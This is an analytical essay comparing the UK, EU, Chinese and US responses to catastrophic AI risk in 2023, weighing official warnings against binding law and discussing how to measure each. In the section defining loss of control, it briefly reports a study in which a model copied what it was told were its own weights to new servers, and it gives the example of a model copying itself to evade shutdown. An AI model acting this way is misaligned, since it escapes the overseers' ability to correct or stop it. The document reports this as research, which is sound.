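# Official Warnings and Binding Law in the 2023 Responses to Advanced AI Risk: The UK, EU, China and US Compared

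## The four responses of 2023 and the claim of earlier neglect

In 2023 the governments of the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and the United States each responded to the rapid progress of artificial intelligence (AI), and they did so in very different ways. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI might lead to human extinction, and his government passed no law about it. The institutions of the EU agreed on the terms of the AI Act, a general law on the technology with special duties for the makers of the most powerful models. China enforced rules that mostly concern the content AI services produce. The US president ordered the developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. (The EU is not a state, but its laws bind companies directly, so it counts as a government here.)

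Much of these governments' attention went to familiar problems such as fraud, fake images, copyright and bias in hiring. A smaller part of the debate concerned the chance that advanced AI might kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Whether governments had ignored this danger before 2023, as that year's events might suggest, depends a good deal on whether one looks at what they say or at what they require people to do. The same is true of which of the four went on to take it most seriously.

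### From ChatGPT to the AI Act

- 30 November 2022: The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers requests in fluent prose. HISTORY.com's editors, in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), write that it soon set records for the speed of its growth.
- 30 May 2023: A San Francisco non-profit made public a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known of the scientists and company heads who signed it.
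- July 2023: The Chinese authorities issued measures on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, date them to August, when they took effect.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed a long order on AI, which appeared two days later as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).
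- 1–2 November 2023: The UK held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed a joint text there, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). China and the US were among them. In a press release the UK Government (2023) called it a "world-first agreement".
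- 8 December 2023: Negotiators for the European Parliament and for the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political deal on the AI Act. That is the date in ERA Portal Austria's *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023); Chun and colleagues put it a day later.

Any ranking of the four by their laws depends on the date chosen. By the end of December, little of this was legally binding. The EU's deal was provisional, and Parliament and Council still had to adopt the text formally, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. They passed it in May 2024, according to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duty on companies. (Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according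 to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.) The Bletchley Declaration created no duties at all. China was the only one of the four whose new rules for AI companies were certainly in force when the year ended. S&P Global's *How 4 major governments are regulating generative AI* (2023) reported on 6 December that China's internet regulator had approved 15 generative AI services.

### The extinction statement

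The May statement called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposed no measures. It drew attention because of its signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the leading companies in the field. The leaders of Meta did not. The Center for AI Safety's list of notable signatories also included professors from Chinese universities and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, but nobody then leading a government.

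The organisers' immediate aim was to change what people felt able to say. They wrote in the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, on the web forum LessWrong, they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can air in public without embarrassment.

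Only five months after the statement, all four governments signed a declaration that mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and "unintended issues of control". It is hard to tell how much the statement contributed, since ChatGPT had by then been changing the discussion of AI for most of a year.

### The terms of the debate

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks, including drafting letters, summarising articles and writing computer code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, distinguishes the model from the system, which is the finished product a company makes by combining one or more models with components such as a chat window, filters and web access. The distinction has legal consequences because the EU attached its strictest new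 duties for this kind of AI to models.

Developers train such a model by running huge quantities of text, images and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers when it makes mistakes. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Biden's order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a model. It also covered any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or a little under twelve days.

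Lawmakers use the number of training operations as a stand-in for capability because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models and a developer can estimate the number in advance. The measure is rough because it omits refinements made after the initial training and extra computation used while the finished model is running. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from these two sources.

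Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or other harm on the largest scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control. An example of misuse would be someone with no scientific training making a biological weapon with a model's help. Extinction is the extreme case, but a catastrophe could fall far short of it. The distinction matters when reading official texts because the Bletchley Declaration uses the word "catastrophic" but not "extinction".

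Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself to other computers when its developer tries to switch it off, and keep running there. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which researchers presented code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to a model as its own. Given the opportunity, the model copied them to new servers.

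*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper on the engineering of safety-critical systems, compares two definitions of loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues also require that there be "no clear path to regaining control". If a company lost control of a model for an afternoon but knew all along how to regain it, the episode would meet the EU's definition but not the stricter one.

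The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. But Bengio and colleagues warn readers that they use the term for what happens to a society when AI spreads through it, such as disruption of the labour market.

### Binding law and soft law

A binding obligation is a duty, set by law or lawful order, that its addressee must meet whether it agrees or not. Soft law sets expectations without legal duties, through principles, guidance, declarations and voluntary commitments. The US produced an example of each within about three months. In July 2023 a number of leading developers made voluntary safety commitments, following hearings in Congress and a White House meeting, both recounted by Schuett and colleagues. In October Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to "require" information from the developers of the largest models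 about their training runs and safety tests, and a company could not decline simply because it did not want to report.

The Bletchley Declaration is entirely soft law, so a government could sign it without changing any of its rules. In it, the governments "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" developers to be transparent, and accept that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

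The distinction between soft and binding law is separate from the distinction between vague and precise norms. Schuett and colleagues contrast a broad principle, that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", with a detailed rule that prescribes a particular testing protocol. A legislature can make either compulsory. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with compulsory principles because, they argue, regulators understand the risks poorly and detailed rules date quickly. A voluntary pledge can also specify exactly which tests a company will run.

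### Two ways to neglect a risk

The claim of earlier neglect is that before 2023 governments gave catastrophic AI risk little or no attention and took little or no action on it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, came close to making this claim in the May press release. He said that governments and the AI industry "need to also seriously confront" the possibility that future AI could threaten human existence, which suggests that they were not already doing so.

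The phrase "attention or action" is a problem because it combines two failings that can occur together or separately. A government can neglect a risk by never mentioning it, or by not legally requiring anyone to address it.

| | Requires something about the risk | Requires nothing about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the risk | No neglect | Neglect in law |
| Never mentions the risk | Neglect in speech | Neglect in speech and in law |

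Hendrycks wanted governments to do better in both speech and law. The statement was meant to open up discussion, and in the same press release he called for guardrails and new institutions. A government that responded only with speeches would have ended its neglect in speech but not in law. That is roughly the British position in 2023, although the UK also set up an AI Safety Institute. The institute did not oblige companies to do anything, but its staff and money were a form of action that the table does not capture well.

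A government could also impose a requirement that bears on a risk it never mentions. S&P Global reported that companies in China must submit security assessments and get clearance before releasing AI products to the public. Such a check could in principle stop a model that would help someone build a weapon. But other Chinese rules in the same report, such as the ban on AI content that subverts state power, suggest that regulators had different worries in mind. Whether the clearance requirement counts as action on catastrophic risk depends on whether a duty must be aimed at that risk or can count because it might reduce the risk incidentally.

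"Neglect" also implies blame, but a government is not automatically to blame for lacking a rule. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. A government that studied the danger in 2019 and concluded that it was too soon to legislate would have neglected the risk in law, but it would be unfair to call it careless. This defence is weaker for a government that never mentioned the risk, because mentioning a risk is far easier than regulating it and entrenches nothing. Still, the organisers of the May statement evidently thought that speaking up had drawbacks too.

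### What a change of measure might do

The ranking of the four governments and the explanation of their earlier conduct might not hold if they were based on binding obligations instead of official statements.

There are early signs that ranking the four by their warnings gives a different order from ranking them by their binding rules. All four signed the joint declaration at Bletchley, so they differ only in what each said separately, and Sunak's warning puts the UK at or near the front. S&P Global's comparison, which contrasts light-touch governments with prescriptive ones, places the EU's proposed bans and China's clearance system at the prescriptive end. The US order seems milder because it requires developers to share test results but bans nothing outright. The UK appears only as the convenor of the summit. The order could shift again if only duties aimed at catastrophe were counted.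 China might well fall, and the US might rise, since Biden's order named both mass-casualty weapons and "the evasion of human control" among the dangers that brought a model within its scope.

The explanation of earlier conduct seems to depend just as much on how the puzzle is framed. If the puzzle is why governments said so little before 2023, ignorance and the fear of sounding absurd are natural answers, and ChatGPT and the May statement would be good candidates for what changed. Chun and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in a bill under discussion since 2021.

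Ignorance explains much less about why governments required so little. British ministers knew of the danger by November 2023, since they had invited many other countries to discuss it, but they still passed no law. Something else held them back, perhaps doubt about what a sensible rule would look like or worry about driving companies away. The same concern could have held back a government in 2019, no matter how much its officials knew.

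## Official statements about catastrophic risk and how to measure them

A single speech, such as Sunak's warning of extinction, is weak evidence for ranking the four governments by what they said in 2023. A fair comparison requires deciding which statements to collect and how to score them. Social scientists call the scoring step "coding". A reader, or now often a language model, assigns each text a category or a number under written rules. Two careful coders who follow different rules can rank the governments differently after reading the same speeches.

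Official speech is what a government says about a risk, whether or not it creates any duty. It appears in speeches, declarations and strategies, but binding texts can contain it too. The dangers listed in Biden's order, for example, count as official speech regardless of what the order required.

### Who speaks, and to whom

Heads of government, ministers and diplomats on duty speak for the state, but opposition politicians do not, and scientists at state academies usually do not. Excluding the opposition means losing some rich data. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), for example, tracks speeches on AI in 33 parliaments, where government critics speak alongside ministers. Such debates show how much politicians as a group care about AI, which can differ greatly from what the government says.

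Official EU statements are hard to identify because several people can claim to speak for the EU. The president of the European Commission heads the body that proposes EU laws, but Parliament and the Council adopt them. Her speeches are the closest EU equivalent to a prime minister's, so it seems reasonable to count them. A diplomat from a member state, such as France or Malta, speaks for that state rather than for the EU.

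What officials say about risk also depends on their audience. A minister will talk about danger when opening an AI safety summit, but probably about jobs at a trade fair. Comparing one country's summit speech with another's trade-fair speech would therefore mostly measure the difference between the events. Comparing governments that spoke on the same topic on the same day is safer, although such occasions are rare.

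### Words, hedges and length

Official statements can express worry about a catastrophe in many ways, but three dangers are worth recording separately: human extinction, loss of control, and weapons that kill on a mass scale. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats loss of control and "CBRN uplift" (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) as the clearest signs that a rule is about general-purpose AI, because narrower systems do not pose these risks. Its definition of loss of control also includes systems that resist human oversight and systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

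A cruder approach is to sort texts by time horizon. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate after ChatGPT, classed an article as about short-term risk if it discussed concrete dangers in the near future, and as about long-term risk if the dangers were hypothetical or existential. This division matches how people argued about AI in 2023, but it is poorly suited to identifying warnings of catastrophe. A warning that existing models might help someone make a pathogen would probably count as short-term, together with job losses and misinformation, however many people the pathogen could kill.

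Almost every statement about a future danger contains a "may" or a "could", so marking speakers down for hedging would be pointless. It is more useful to ask whose claim it is. A government can assert a danger in its own voice, quote somebody else's warning with approval, promise to act if evidence turns up, or mention other people's worries without endorsing them. These are quite different levels of commitment, and a keyword search would not distinguish between them.

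Finally, a coder has to decide whether to count mentions of a risk, measure how much space each one gets, or do both. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) do both in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They give a document 1 point if it never mentions a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it sets out clear measures, typically over a paragraph or more. Breadth is the share of all documents that score at least 2. Depth is the share of those documents that score 3.

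One government can score higher on breadth while another scores higher on depth, and which of them says more about a risk is then a subjective judgment. For example, one government might mention loss of control in 60 of 200 speeches (30% breadth) and discuss it fully in 3 of those 60 (5% depth), while another mentions it in 10 of 200 (5% breadth) and discusses it fully in 5 of those 10 (50% depth).

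Hung and colleagues designed their scale for governance documents, and it works less well for speeches. A long speech about extinction that proposed no measures would fit neither a 2, which is for brief mentions, nor a 3, which requires measures. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3, on which a text that only refers to a risk gets 1, however alarming it is, and a 3 requires enforcement. For measuring speech alone, a count of the sentences about catastrophic risk is fairer.

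### Four governments in one room

The UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, held on 18 July 2023, offers the best natural comparison of official statements. All fifteen members spoke on the same theme, the "opportunities and risks for international peace and security", and the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) records every speech verbatim. The UK, China and the US are members. The EU is not a member and did not speak, but France, an EU member state, did.

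James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, said that AI could help states and others pursue weapons of mass destruction, but could also help stop their spread. He later said that AI companies would need to work with governments to "minimize the risks to humanity". He did not explain the phrase, which could cover anything from extinction to unemployment. He also raised strategic stability, decisions to kill on the battlefield, and disinformation.

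Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador, came closer to describing loss of control. He wanted to keep AI from running away "like a wild horse", to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", and to make sure that people could press a "pause button at critical moments". "Risks beyond human control" could mean any harm that people cannot prevent, but the pause button suggests that he was concerned about AI that might not stop when told. His remarks therefore imply a warning, even if he was setting out principles.

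Neither the American nor the French delegate mentioned any of the three catastrophic dangers. The American, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, named misinformation, bias, malicious cyber operations and human rights abuses. He said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people" and that military AI must be accountable to a human chain of command. The French delegate, Nicolas de Rivière, spoke of more sophisticated cyberattacks, changes in the nature of war and, "above all", cheap mass disinformation, with examples from Mali, the Central African Republic and the war in Ukraine.

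| 18 July 2023 | Mass-casualty weapons | Loss of control | Extinction | Sentences on these dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | No | No | 1 of 32 |
| China | No | Yes | No | 3 of 49 |
| US | No | No | No | 0 |
| France | No | No | No | 0 |

The last column shows that small changes in what counts as catastrophic risk can change the order. On this count, China gave about 6% of its speech to catastrophic dangers and the UK about 3%. Including the vague phrase "risks to humanity" doubles the UK's share to match China's. The UK ranks first if only weapons are counted, and China ranks first if only control is counted.

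The table leaves out the EU, whose score for the meeting is missing rather than zero. Using France in its place would be a mistake. De Rivière said that France was working on rules within the EU, and Malta's delegate described the draft AI Act, but neither claimed to speak for the EU.

Some of the strongest language came from smaller countries, so a strong warning is evidently not a sign that a country has an AI industry to regulate. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that some models had shown capabilities beyond "the understanding and control of their creators", which might lead to catastrophic outcomes. The minister proposed a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Brazil's delegate gave what he called a "very stern warning" about AI and weapons of mass destruction, and in the same speech advised the Council against treating AI mainly as a security matter.

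The UK also contributed more to the meeting than its two sentences. The British mission announced the theme in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023) and attached a note to guide the discussion. Security Council Report's preview, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes the meeting as one of the signature events of the British presidency. Putting a subject on the agenda is a form of attention that a count of alarming words does not measure.

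### Traps in the record

The word "extinction" occurs only once in the English record. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". Coding the speakers by nationality would wrongly attribute this warning, the gravest of the day, to China. Although the academy is a state body, Yi had come as an invited expert, under the rule that lets the Council hear from outsiders, and he began by saying that he was offering his "personal view". Zhang thanked him and called the two experts' insights helpful, but this was ordinary courtesy and did not commit China to anything. Jack Clark of the American company Anthropic was likewise not speaking for the US when he told the Council that a system that understands biology might help to make biological weapons.

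Searching for "existential" is no better. It turns up António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who spoke for the UN and not for any government. He said that AI's own creators had warned of "catastrophic and existential risks" and that it would be a dereliction not to act. The search also turns up Mozambique's conditional proposal and a remark by Ecuador's delegate about the use of robots in war. (He asked separately how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us".) The search misses Albania's delegate, who raised the danger to civilisation without using the word, but attributed the idea to "some, more alarmist" people. "Control" is even worse, because so many speakers meant human control of weapons on the battlefield.

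Perhaps the oddest statement to measure came from Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy. He read out a chatbot's list of the threats that AI poses, including cyberweapons and weapons that fire without human involvement, but he was arguing that the supposed connection between AI and threats to peace was "somewhat artificial". A program that counts mentions of threats would wrongly class Russia among the worried countries.

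Translation adds another difficulty. The UN's English record of Zhang's speech has "pause button", but *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), an unofficial English copy in Georgetown University's AGORA database of AI governance documents, has "stop button". Zhang spoke in Chinese, and the Chinese record, the UN Security Council's *S/PV.9381* (2023), shows that he said 摁下停止键, "press the stop key". The UN accepts corrections only to the original language of a speech, which is another reason to prefer the Chinese record. The difference is small, but a button that stops a system for good is a stronger safeguard than one that interrupts it.

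AGORA's labels would also mislead a careless user. The database files the speech as a document that the Chinese central government has "proposed" but not yet enacted, as though it were a bill. It lists four kinds of harm for the speech, including discrimination and detrimental content, but not loss of control. A second editor has not yet reviewed these labels.

Coding from news reports would be worse still. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) opens with China's "runaway horse" metaphor and the American warning against censorship. Those are fair choices for a journalist, but someone who read only the opening would miss China's statement about the button.

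### The extinction statement in Strasbourg

The EU's best-known statement of the year came two months later, on 13 September 2023, when Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) told the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* that people should not underestimate the "very real threats" from AI. She then read out the whole of the May statement on extinction, which she credited to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. Her address came six weeks before the speech in which Sunak, the British prime minister, raised extinction.

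Von der Leyen was quoting experts when she used the word, but she chose the sentence herself and offered it as evidence for threats she had just called real. It therefore belongs in the class of warnings quoted with approval, which is much stronger than Albania's remark about alarmists. Counting only what leaders assert in their own voice would exclude it, which seems too strict.

But the passage was short. She moved on to the AI Act, a proposed global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate science, and a plan to let start-ups train their models on Europe's supercomputers. None of these was specifically a response to the risk of extinction. Three days earlier, she had introduced AI to G20 leaders by saying that it has risks "but also offers tremendous opportunities" (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). The G20 is an economic forum,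 so the milder opening may reflect its audience more than her opinions.

### Why the Bletchley Declaration cannot separate the four

The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK Government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", "either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of the most advanced AI models. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Under the rules above, the warning counts as a catastrophic danger asserted by the signatories themselves.

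All four governments signed the joint declaration, so it doesn't change their ranking. Its text doesn't show which governments asked for the word "catastrophic" and which only accepted it. Diplomats often sign joint declarations because refusing would be more trouble, so a signature is better evidence of what a government will tolerate than of what worries it. The declaration does show that by November all four were willing to sign a statement that used the word.

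Press summaries made the agreement sound bigger than it was. Reuters's *Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety* (James and Suleiman, 2023) described it as an effort to boost cooperation on safety. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the signatories had agreed that AI poses "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The declaration itself concerns the most capable models, mentions a potential for harm, and does not say that humanity as a whole is at stake.

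The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a narrower statement issued the next day by the summit's chair, lists the US, the EU and the UK, but not China, among those who recognised the importance of working with companies on testing. This difference is not very useful for comparing the governments. China might not have been invited to the meeting, so its absence from the list may reflect who attended more than how seriously Beijing took the danger.

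### What text analysis has found

Coding speeches by hand is slow, and coders may be tempted to pick the striking ones. Computers can process whole archives, but so far we have learned surprisingly little about catastrophe from the large studies, even though we have learned a good deal about how officials and politicians discuss AI.

The parliamentary study *Meeting the Coming Wave* finds that speeches on AI rose from 1.06% of substantive debate in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026, while the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these figures shows that speeches on AI and work rose from about 0.2% of substantive debate to nearly 0.6%, while speeches on all other AI topics, including copyright and autonomous weapons, rose from about 0.9% to 1.1%. Any discussion of catastrophe that did not also touch on jobs is part of that second group. The study also finds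 that parties differ less in how much they discuss AI and work than in what they say about it, so measuring volume alone can miss most of the politics.

In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues studied eight official EU documents issued from 2019 to 2025, including the AI Act. They split the documents into sentences, then used software to convert each sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning and group similar sentences into 227 clusters. Experts then named 100 themes from these clusters. About 14% of the clusters made too little sense to name.

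The documents focused on ethics, data governance and risks to vulnerable groups before the Act, and on enforcement and compliance after it. Catastrophe is not among the main themes that Golpayegani and colleagues describe, but they may well have missed it because of their method. They found that "risk" remained prominent throughout, and a theme with that name can cover both biased hiring tools and engineered plagues. The eight documents also include no speeches, so von der Leyen's address could not have affected the result. They also review a study by Suter and colleagues that does cover debates, in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland. Golpayegani and colleagues describe its main finding as a greater interest in AI literacy and ethics.

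In the largest study of American texts, Hung and colleagues applied their scale to 684 federal documents, proposed and enacted, with activity between January 2020 and January 2026. Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. For nearly all of the 24 risks, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned the risk discussed it in depth. System security, robustness and governance failures came up more often than environmental harm or the dangers of many AI systems interacting. These categories mostly describe how something goes wrong rather than how severe the harm is. For example, a security failure could expose customers' addresses or let somebody steal a model capable of designing weapons.

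This study used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for scoring, and there is still little evidence that such models score reliably. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs AGORA, describes the pilot, which compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which did the mapping with CSET, warns that the models tend to mark documents as covering risks that they do not really cover. It also cautions that the collection is mostly American and does not represent the world. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) adds that commercial models' assessments of policy texts vary with the model and the wording of the request.

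Over-generous scoring distorts a count most when the topic is rare. If 10 of the 684 documents discussed loss of control, and the model found all of them but also wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, the resulting list would include about 13 false cases, more than half its total. The same error rate would hardly matter for a common topic such as data protection, but for catastrophic risk somebody still has to read the passages.

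### How stable the ranking is

Judging only by their Security Council statements, the UK and China said more about catastrophe than the US and France, and most sensible scoring rules give that result. Only a rule that required the word "extinction" or "existential" would score all four at zero. Whether the UK or China ranks first depends on whether the rule gives more weight to weapons or to loss of control, and there is no neutral way to decide that.

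The rankings at the bottom of the table are no more reliable. The US scored nothing on 18 July, but on 30 October Biden signed an order that named two of the three dangers. American officials may have changed their minds in those fifteen weeks, but the July meeting's focus on peace and security, or one diplomat's brief, would explain the earlier silence just as well. The EU had no score in July, but by mid-September it was the only one of the four whose leader had read the extinction statement to a parliament. A ranking of statements made through September would therefore put the EU first on extinction, and including Sunak's October speech would tie the UK with it.

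These changes in rank are large because the counts are tiny. The British and Chinese speeches differed by two sentences, and the case for ranking von der Leyen first on extinction depends on one quotation. One more speech by a senior official could reorder the list. Official statements put the UK in the leading group under most rules and give no good reason to call the EU, China or the US silent, but they do not support a ranking from first to fourth.

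## What makes a duty binding and how to measure it

Two coders will seldom disagree about whether a law exists, because it has an official text and a date and specifies who must obey it. In this respect, laws are easier to compare than speeches. The coders may well disagree about how much a law demands. Binding duties vary in their penalties, from heavy fines to none, and in their subjects, from engineered pandemics to insults to the state.

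### Obligation, precision and delegation

The study of treaties offers a useful way to describe these differences. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes rules by their obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means that a rule legally binds those it addresses, so their conduct is open to scrutiny under the general rules and procedures of a legal system. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and sometimes make further rules. An act of Congress that caps emissions of a pollutant has all three properties because it binds everyone in the country, it states the limit, and an agency and the courts apply it.

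Each property is a matter of degree and can vary without the others, as some of their examples show.

| Example | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Sherman Act, the American antitrust law | High | Low | High |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

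The Sherman Act bans "conspiracies in restraint of trade" without listing them, but court precedents have come to define them. Abbott and colleagues regard many such arrangements as virtually equal to those that score high on every measure. The Vienna Convention was also vague, but no independent body had the authority to decide what it required. So a statute that merely required AI developers to keep their models safe would mean little unless an agency could decide what "safe" means, in which case it would give that agency great power.

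*The Concept of International Delegation* points out that greater precision can reduce delegation, because drafters who spell everything out leave less for others to decide. In 1998 the US pressed for exact definitions of the crimes a new international criminal court would try, because it wanted to avoid a broad delegation of authority.

A legal obligation can also be weaker than it looks. The UN climate convention is formally binding, but it requires countries to take various measures only after considering their own priorities and circumstances.

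Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out of their definition whether people comply with a rule, what the rule is about and how demanding it is. If the definition included compliance, nobody could ask whether making a rule more legal increases compliance. They also warn that a precise rule need not constrain people more than a vague one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour might slow down for a sign saying "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55. For judging how governments treated catastrophic AI risk, the omission of content matters most, because a regulation on dog food labelling could score high on all three properties.

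Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, object that the definition is too narrow, because law also depends on legitimacy, custom and how well it fits what people already do. This is a fair point about AI companies, which might keep a promise for the sake of their reputations and neglect a law that they expect no official to apply. But comparing what governments said with what they required is only possible with a narrow definition, because if every influence on conduct counted as an obligation, a sufficiently persuasive speech would count as one too.

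### Seven questions about a duty

Obligation works well as an entry test that excludes any rule that does not legally bind anyone. Seven questions about the remaining rules cover most of what Abbott and colleagues leave out.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | An order to an agency reaches companies only if the agency acts on it. |
| What triggers it? | A trigger at public release misses a model that its developer uses only in-house. |
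| What must the addressee do? | Reporting a test result is less of a burden than waiting for permission. |
| Which harm does it address? | A strict rule may have nothing to do with catastrophe. |
| What sanction follows a breach? | A large company may hardly notice a fine, but it will notice the closure of its service. |
| Does anyone enforce it? | An agency may have powers that it never uses. |
| How easily can a government withdraw it? | A president can revoke an order alone, while repealing a statute takes a legislature. |

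Most of these questions concern regulatory bite, which is how far an obligation constrains those it applies to in practice. The question about harm instead identifies targeted obligations, which are binding obligations triggered by or directed at capabilities that could cause catastrophe.

A duty can be targeted through its trigger or through its content. South Korea's AI Basic Act is targeted through its trigger. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Act requires safety measures for "high-performance" AI, a class defined partly by training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations. Compute is only a proxy for dangerous capability, but dangerous capability is the right thing to target. A duty to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon would be targeted through its content, whichever models it covered.

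A general cybersecurity law is untargeted, although it might stop a thief from stealing the weights of a dangerous model. China's clearance requirement is probably untargeted too. These duties should still score above zero because they are binding and may incidentally reduce the risk, but they are poor evidence that a government had catastrophe in mind.

### Agreed, adopted, in force, enforced

Politicians first agree on the text of an AI law, as the EU's negotiators did in December 2023. A legislature or an authorized official then adopts it. The law may come into force much later, and even then it may not be enforced. Journalists often report that a government "has passed" an AI law when it has done something short of adopting one.

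Governments can stop at any of these points. Prabhakar and colleagues mention the AI Diffusion Rule, an American rule on the export of advanced chips, which the government adopted but rescinded before it came into force.

A law in force may not yet require anything of a particular company. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions on general-purpose models applied only from August 2025. The safest date to record is therefore the day a particular duty starts to apply to those it binds, with earlier dates treated as evidence of a government's intentions.

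Enforcement is the hardest stage to observe. A fine or a suspension order is good evidence of it, but an absence of fines may mean that companies are complying, that the regulator has too few staff, or that officials prefer to settle matters informally.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary promises to the Biden administration that were easy to mistake for law. The Associated Press headline was *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), and the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) states that companies "have a duty" to make sure products are safe before release.

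The duty in that sentence is moral. The same text calls the promises voluntary and "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No law required companies to sign, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

Yet the commitments addressed catastrophic risk more directly than most binding rules do. The companies promised to red-team their new models, which means attacking them to find flaws, with significant attention to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models' ability to copy themselves. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, so they did not require companies to test models already on sale.

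Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024, for the 16 companies that had signed by then. The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which had joined only in July 2024. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

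A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. Some of the 16 also do little model development, so they have few weights to guard. The 17% therefore probably understates what companies did. But this uncertainty is a consequence of soft law, since the White House created no way to check, while a regulator with the power to demand records could have found out.

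Wang and colleagues also note that the commitments survived the revocation of Biden's executive order. Their formal survival is weak evidence that they are binding, because a company can abandon them without penalty even if no one revokes them.

### Codes of practice, unenforced laws and vague statutes

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but Prabhakar and colleagues describe it as a way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that declines to sign the code does not break the law, but it must still meet the Act's requirements and persuade the regulator of this by some other means. It makes sense to count only the statutory obligation and treat the code as making it more precise. Counting both would inflate the EU's total, and ignoring the code would make the Act look vaguer than it is in practice.

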